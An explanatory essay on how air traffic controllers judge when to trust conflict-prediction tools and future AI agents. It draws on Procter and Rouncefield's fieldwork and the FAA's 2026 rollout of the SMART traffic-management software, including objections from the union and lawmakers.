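Today's conflict tools make predictions. The controller who found at least half of the displayed conflicts spurious said these alerts could overload a controller who wanted to climb an aircraft. The controller who called a tool right 90% of the time may have meant a different tool, but both figures could be true of the same one. Suppose a tool assesses 100 pairs of aircraft, 10 of which are in conflict, and flags those 10 and 10 others. Half its alerts are spurious, but it is right about 90 of the 100 pairs.

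The second controller takes extra care only where the tool has been wrong before, which is good evidence that controllers do not trust or distrust a tool as a whole. But Procter and Rouncefield do not report how many of the 12 said similar things. They also did not compare controllers' beliefs about a tool with its actual record, so some of those beliefs may be wrong. In the Swedish study of familiar solutions, several controllers described even their own habits incorrectly.

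### Trust contours

Like contour lines on a map, a tool's trust contours separate situations where the tool is more dependable from those where it is less so. The table gives illustrative examples for a tool that predicts conflicts for BAW123.

| Situation | How dependable the tool is | What the controller does |
|---|---|---|
| BAW123 is cruising on a steady track | Very | Uses the prediction after a glance at the traffic |
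| BAW123 is climbing and may be heavy | Less, because the software assumes a typical weight | Checks the actual rate of climb |
| BAW123 has a new clearance that the controller has not yet entered | Not at all for this aircraft | Enters the clearance and looks again |
| BAW123 is about to climb through several busy levels | It finds the real conflicts but adds spurious ones | Picks out the aircraft that matter |

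A flight can pass through several of these regions in ten minutes, so controllers have to apply the contours while traffic is moving.

Procter and Rouncefield conclude that a tool can be useful without being perfectly dependable, as long as controllers can recognise where it is weak. For example, suppose one tool is wrong in 10 of 100 cases, but 9 of those errors occur in situations that controllers know to check. A second tool is wrong in only 2 of 100 cases, but controllers cannot tell those cases from the rest. If controllers check only where they expect trouble, they miss one error with the less accurate tool and two with the more accurate one. The less accurate tool would take more of their time, though.

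### Four resources for judging a tool

In their 2026 paper, Procter and Rouncefield name four resources that controllers use to decide whether to follow a tool.

**Known edge cases** are situations in which controllers have learned, from experience or from colleagues, to check the tool's output. Controllers can use this knowledge quickly, without working out why the tool fails. But it covers only situations that somebody has already met and recognised as a problem.

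Controllers who understand how the tool works can identify weaknesses that nobody has encountered yet. A controller who knows that conflict detection depends on recorded clearances can predict that if an aircraft's clearance is not recorded, every warning about that aircraft will be doubtful, including warnings of conflicts with aircraft that have just entered the sector.

Comparing a tool with others helps when a controller has a specific doubt. If the software warns of a conflict between BAW123 and AEU666, the controller can check the flight data and the levels on the radar display. Agreement between two tools is useful only if one could be wrong without the other. If both use the same prediction of BAW123's climb, an error in that prediction will affect both.

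Training also teaches controllers never to rely solely on a tool. Because this rule applies even when they have no particular reason to doubt the tool, it can protect against errors outside the known edge cases. However, it does not specify how much checking is enough when six aircraft need attention.

### What controllers learn from each other

A watch is a good place to pass on such knowledge because its members work the same shifts in the same room. Besides controllers, a British watch includes a manager, supervisors, trainees and around five assistants. One controller described observing which levels and shortcuts colleagues use, then talking with them about why. Another said that different watches use the same equipment differently. The sociologist Diane Vaughan found similar differences in the United States.

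This kind of learning depends on trust between colleagues. If a controller says that a tool misjudges a certain type of aircraft, the others have to decide whether the tool is wrong or the colleague misread the traffic. Controllers who have worked together for years can judge that better than strangers. They also know when a colleague is too busy to be asked about something odd on the display.

Trust in institutions also supports this learning. It lets controllers rely on a newly qualified colleague or a new tool, and even a newcomer's account of a tool comes from someone who has passed the same training. Procter and Rouncefield call this combination of trust in colleagues, institutions and technology a trust architecture, and argue that providers should adapt it to new agents instead of replacing it.

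The differences between watches suggest that informal learning is limited, because one watch may discover a weakness in a tool that another never hears about. A watch could also come to share a false belief about a tool, for example after one memorable error in a situation where the tool is usually reliable. Procter and Rouncefield do not say how often either happens.

### An agent that rarely errs

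Controllers very quickly learn when they can rely on a tool that is wrong one time in ten. An agent that proposes or issues clearances would have to be far more reliable, which would make its weaknesses harder to learn.

The table shows how long a controller would need to use a tool to have a 95% chance of encountering at least one error. The times are based on 28 proposals an hour, one for each conflict in the earlier example of a sector with 16 aircraft. The last column shows the time needed if 20 controllers use the same tool separately and tell each other about every error.

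| Tool is wrong | One controller | Each of 20 controllers |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 10 proposals | 1 hour | 3 minutes |
| Once in 100 | 11 hours | About half an hour |
| Once in 1,000 | 107 hours | 5 hours |
| Once in 10,000 | 1,070 hours | 53 hours |

Sharing experience matters much more when errors are rare. These times are also optimistic, because controllers may not notice every error. If they noticed one in five, they would need five times as long. They also cannot tell from a single error what kind of situation causes it.

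Copies of an agent share the same weaknesses, so what a controller learns about an agent in one sector could help every watch that uses it, provided somebody passes the lesson on. The lesson would still need checking against the traffic in other sectors.

### An agent that changes or errs in strange ways

An update can make some of what controllers have learned about a tool out of date. Between its two examinations, Hawk stopped missing agreed exit levels. A controller who had worked with the earlier version might have wasted time by continuing to check them. A new version could also be worse in a situation where controllers have learned to trust the old one, which is more dangerous.

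Frequent updates may leave controllers too little time to learn when to rely on a tool. For example, an agent might make about 30 proposals an hour and be wrong once in 1,000. If its developers update it after every 100 hours that a controller spends with it, the controller will see about three errors in each version, which is rarely enough to show a pattern.

Controllers can anticipate many of their colleagues' mistakes because they make similar ones themselves, such as forgetting an aircraft they stopped at an intermediate level. That experience is less helpful with an agent. For example, Hawk treated an aircraft that was only slowly catching up with another as a problem, but controllers did not. Controllers who understood Hawk's rules could explain that error and more easily predict others. A neural network is harder to understand that well.

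The rule never to rely on a tool alone is easy to apply to an agent that only advises, because the controller still makes the decision. It is harder to apply to an agent that controls the sector under supervision, because a supervisor who independently confirmed every clearance would be doing much of the work the agent was meant to take over. The provider would have to replace the rule with more specific ones, for example on which clearances to check and when to take back control.

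Comparing the agent with other tools could still help if the provider kept those tools independent of it. If the agent used the conflict-detection software to choose its clearances, that software would tend to show no conflicts, even when its predictions were wrong. Procter and Rouncefield also want the agent's display to help controllers judge the agent from moment to moment, so that controllers do not have to do all the adapting. One way to do this would be the warning EASA asks for when a system is operating outside its intended conditions.

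### SMART and the people who use it

The introduction of Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART) in the United States shows how some of these problems arise in practice, though its users are traffic managers, not the controllers who separate aircraft. The software combines about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths and controller staffing, to predict where demand will exceed capacity and recommend changes to routes and schedules. According to the FAA's fact sheet of the same name, airlines and the agency often plan from different data, so problems may appear only when flights are at the gate or already in the air.

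Pope (2026) reports in *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool* that specialists at a SMART centre in Washington review the data and send the software's recommendations to the FAA's command centre in Virginia. The command centre forwards them to the facilities responsible for the airspace, where local managers decide whether to act.

This review should catch some bad advice, but it also makes the software look more reliable to local managers than it is. Suppose the software produces 100 recommendations, of which 80 are good, and the specialists remove 15 of the 20 bad ones. Local managers then see 85 recommendations, of which 94% are good. If the FAA later shortened the review to save time, that share could fall towards 80% even though the software had not changed.

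Traffic managers also get less feedback than controllers. A controller usually finds out within minutes whether two aircraft would have come too close. A manager who reroutes a flight never sees how long the original route would have taken, so managers have a harder time learning when a tool's advice is poor.

Controllers depend on SMART indirectly. If it predicts 12 aircraft in a sector and 18 arrive, the controller has to handle all 18, perhaps without having seen the forecast. MeriTalk's *FAA Rolls Out AI-Enabled Air Traffic Control Tool at DC Airports* quotes a promise made at the launch that the tool would reduce stress on controllers. It could do so by preventing traffic peaks, but nobody seems to have published measurements of controllers' workload with and without it.

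### From three airports to the whole country

In June 2026, the FAA awarded Air Space Intelligence a 12-year contract worth nearly $876 million for SMART and a related traffic-flow system. CAPA's *US FAA remains on track for SMART software deployment* (2026) reported that an FAA adviser that month promised a "bounded introduction", limited to traffic at 24,000 feet and above. According to Broderick's *FAA Expands On New ATC Software Deployment Details*, the plan was to expand as the agency validated the process.

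On 21 September, the FAA began limited operations of SMART for the three main airports around Washington. FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace* reports that Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy promised a slow rollout and gradual improvement by the following summer. *ИИ-система за $875 млн будет помогать управлять воздушным движением* (2026), a Russian news report, describes an intermediate expansion to the centres in Atlanta, Jacksonville and Miami. On 10 November, 50 days after the launch, the FAA announced that it was expanding SMART to all 22 en-route centres.

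The agency credited the tool with helping to reroute 180 flights in the Washington area, fewer than four a day, saving each an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel. The figures do not show how many recommendations managers rejected, or whether the changes delayed other flights. The sample is also too small to rule out rare failures. Even if none of the 180 changes had caused a problem, the true rate could have been as high as 1.7% (at 95% confidence).

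Phillip Buckendorf, the head of Air Space Intelligence, told KUNR that the machine never makes a decision. He compared SMART to a tool that lets a chess player see four or five moves ahead. Flight dispatchers at Alaska Airlines and other carriers already use similar software from his company. That experience is relevant, but a dispatcher plans for one airline, while the FAA has to balance every airline's interests.

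### Objections from the union and Congress

The National Air Traffic Controllers Association, the controllers' union, said it had not taken part in designing, testing or implementing SMART and could not yet say how the tool would affect the workforce, according to WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026). The union's absence does not show that the tool is unsafe, but controllers who had helped to test it could have told their colleagues what it does well and badly, much as members of a British watch do.

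Representative Don Beyer, whose district includes Reagan National Airport, said on the day of the launch that he had learned controllers had been neither consulted nor trained, according to Common Dreams' *FAA Should Not Use My Constituents as Guinea Pigs*. *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool* (Graham, 2026) reported that a conversation with the head of the FAA eased some of Beyer's worries. He still joined more than two dozen lawmakers in asking for a pause.

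In a letter of 9 October (Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez, 2026), the lawmakers wrote that some frontline safety staff heard about SMART only days before the launch, or not at all. They understood that the FAA would evaluate the tool for 90 days before expanding it nationwide, a period that would have ended on 20 December. They asked what training staff had received, how much weight managers should give to recommendations, and whether the FAA records each acceptance and rejection.

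On 13 October, a group of 23 House Democrats asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to investigate. MeriTalk's *House Democrats Seek GAO Audit of FAA’s AI-Based Air Traffic Tools* reports that the lawmakers questioned the choice of congested airspace for the first trial and feared that SMART might "hallucinate" safety-critical information. The word usually describes language models inventing statements. According to Davis, in *What is the SMART AI tool used in American airports?*, SMART uses predictive AI, not generative AI, so a wrong forecast is the more likely failure.

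Davis also reports that officials said phased testing, staff training and assessments took place before the expansion. This and the complaints could both be true if the FAA trained the SMART centre's specialists but not the controllers who received the resulting traffic. Twenty-four House Democrats wrote in a further letter on 24 November that they had received no substantive evidence of validation, and asked for a reply by 30 November. The FAA said it would respond to them directly, according to CNA's *US lawmakers raise alarm at FAA decision to deploy aviation AI tool*.

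The November letter also mentioned a nationwide ground stop three days after the expansion. AVweb's *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout* reports that the FAA ruled out SMART as a cause because the tool does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system. In early December, the expansion was still in place, and there seems to have been no public reply to the lawmakers' latest questions.

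### Training on known failures

Introducing a tool in stages should give controllers time to learn its weaknesses while few flights depend on it. Procter and Rouncefield recommend training controllers in an agent's methods, strengths and limits. Their interviews support this recommendation indirectly, since controllers use such knowledge every day. But controllers learned much of it from experience, and the fieldwork does not show whether a course can teach it equally well.

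The most promising training would expose trainees to known failures in a simulator. For a conflict tool, an exercise could include an unusually heavy aircraft or a clearance missing from the system. For SMART, it could include a forecast that places a storm in the wrong sector. Trainees should also see similar cases in which the advice is right, or they may learn to reject it every time.

The stages also need to cover different conditions. A trial around Washington between September and November cannot show how managers will use SMART in summer thunderstorms over Florida. A provider could require a minimum number of recommendations in each main kind of weather and traffic, and examine the failures in each, before expanding.

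### Reporting bad advice

The British fieldwork shows that controllers readily share their experience, but it does not show that this experience reaches developers or other watches. A formal reporting system could pass it on if reporting took little time. If controllers rejected a quarter of 28 proposals an hour and took ten seconds to report each rejection, reporting would take 70 seconds an hour. The software could automatically save the traffic picture, the proposal and its own version number, and controllers could explain their rejections after the shift.

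A record of rejections alone would be distorted because it would leave out bad advice that people accepted. The provider should also look for accepted clearances that controllers had to correct soon afterwards. For SMART, it could compare predicted and actual traffic in the sectors concerned.

People also have to feel safe reporting problems. The lawmakers' November letter cited reports that the FAA may have retaliated against employees who raised concerns about SMART's rapid deployment. The allegations are unproven, but staff who believed them might not report bad advice. The FAA could then wrongly conclude from the lack of reports that there were no errors.

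### Training again after an update

Procter and Rouncefield did not test how to retrain controllers when an agent changes, and Hawk's examinations did not involve controllers who relied on it.

A provider could start by running the old and new versions of the tool on the same recorded traffic. Suppose the two versions propose different clearances in 200 of 10,000 conflicts, mostly when an aircraft is climbing behind a slower one. Controllers could practise those cases before using the new version. They should also learn which old faults the developers have fixed, so that they can stop checking for them.

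Some updates will change too much for a short briefing to cover. If the differences are many and follow no clear pattern, controllers cannot reliably predict how the new version will behave from what they know about the old one. The provider should then treat the update as a new tool and start again with a few sectors and light traffic.
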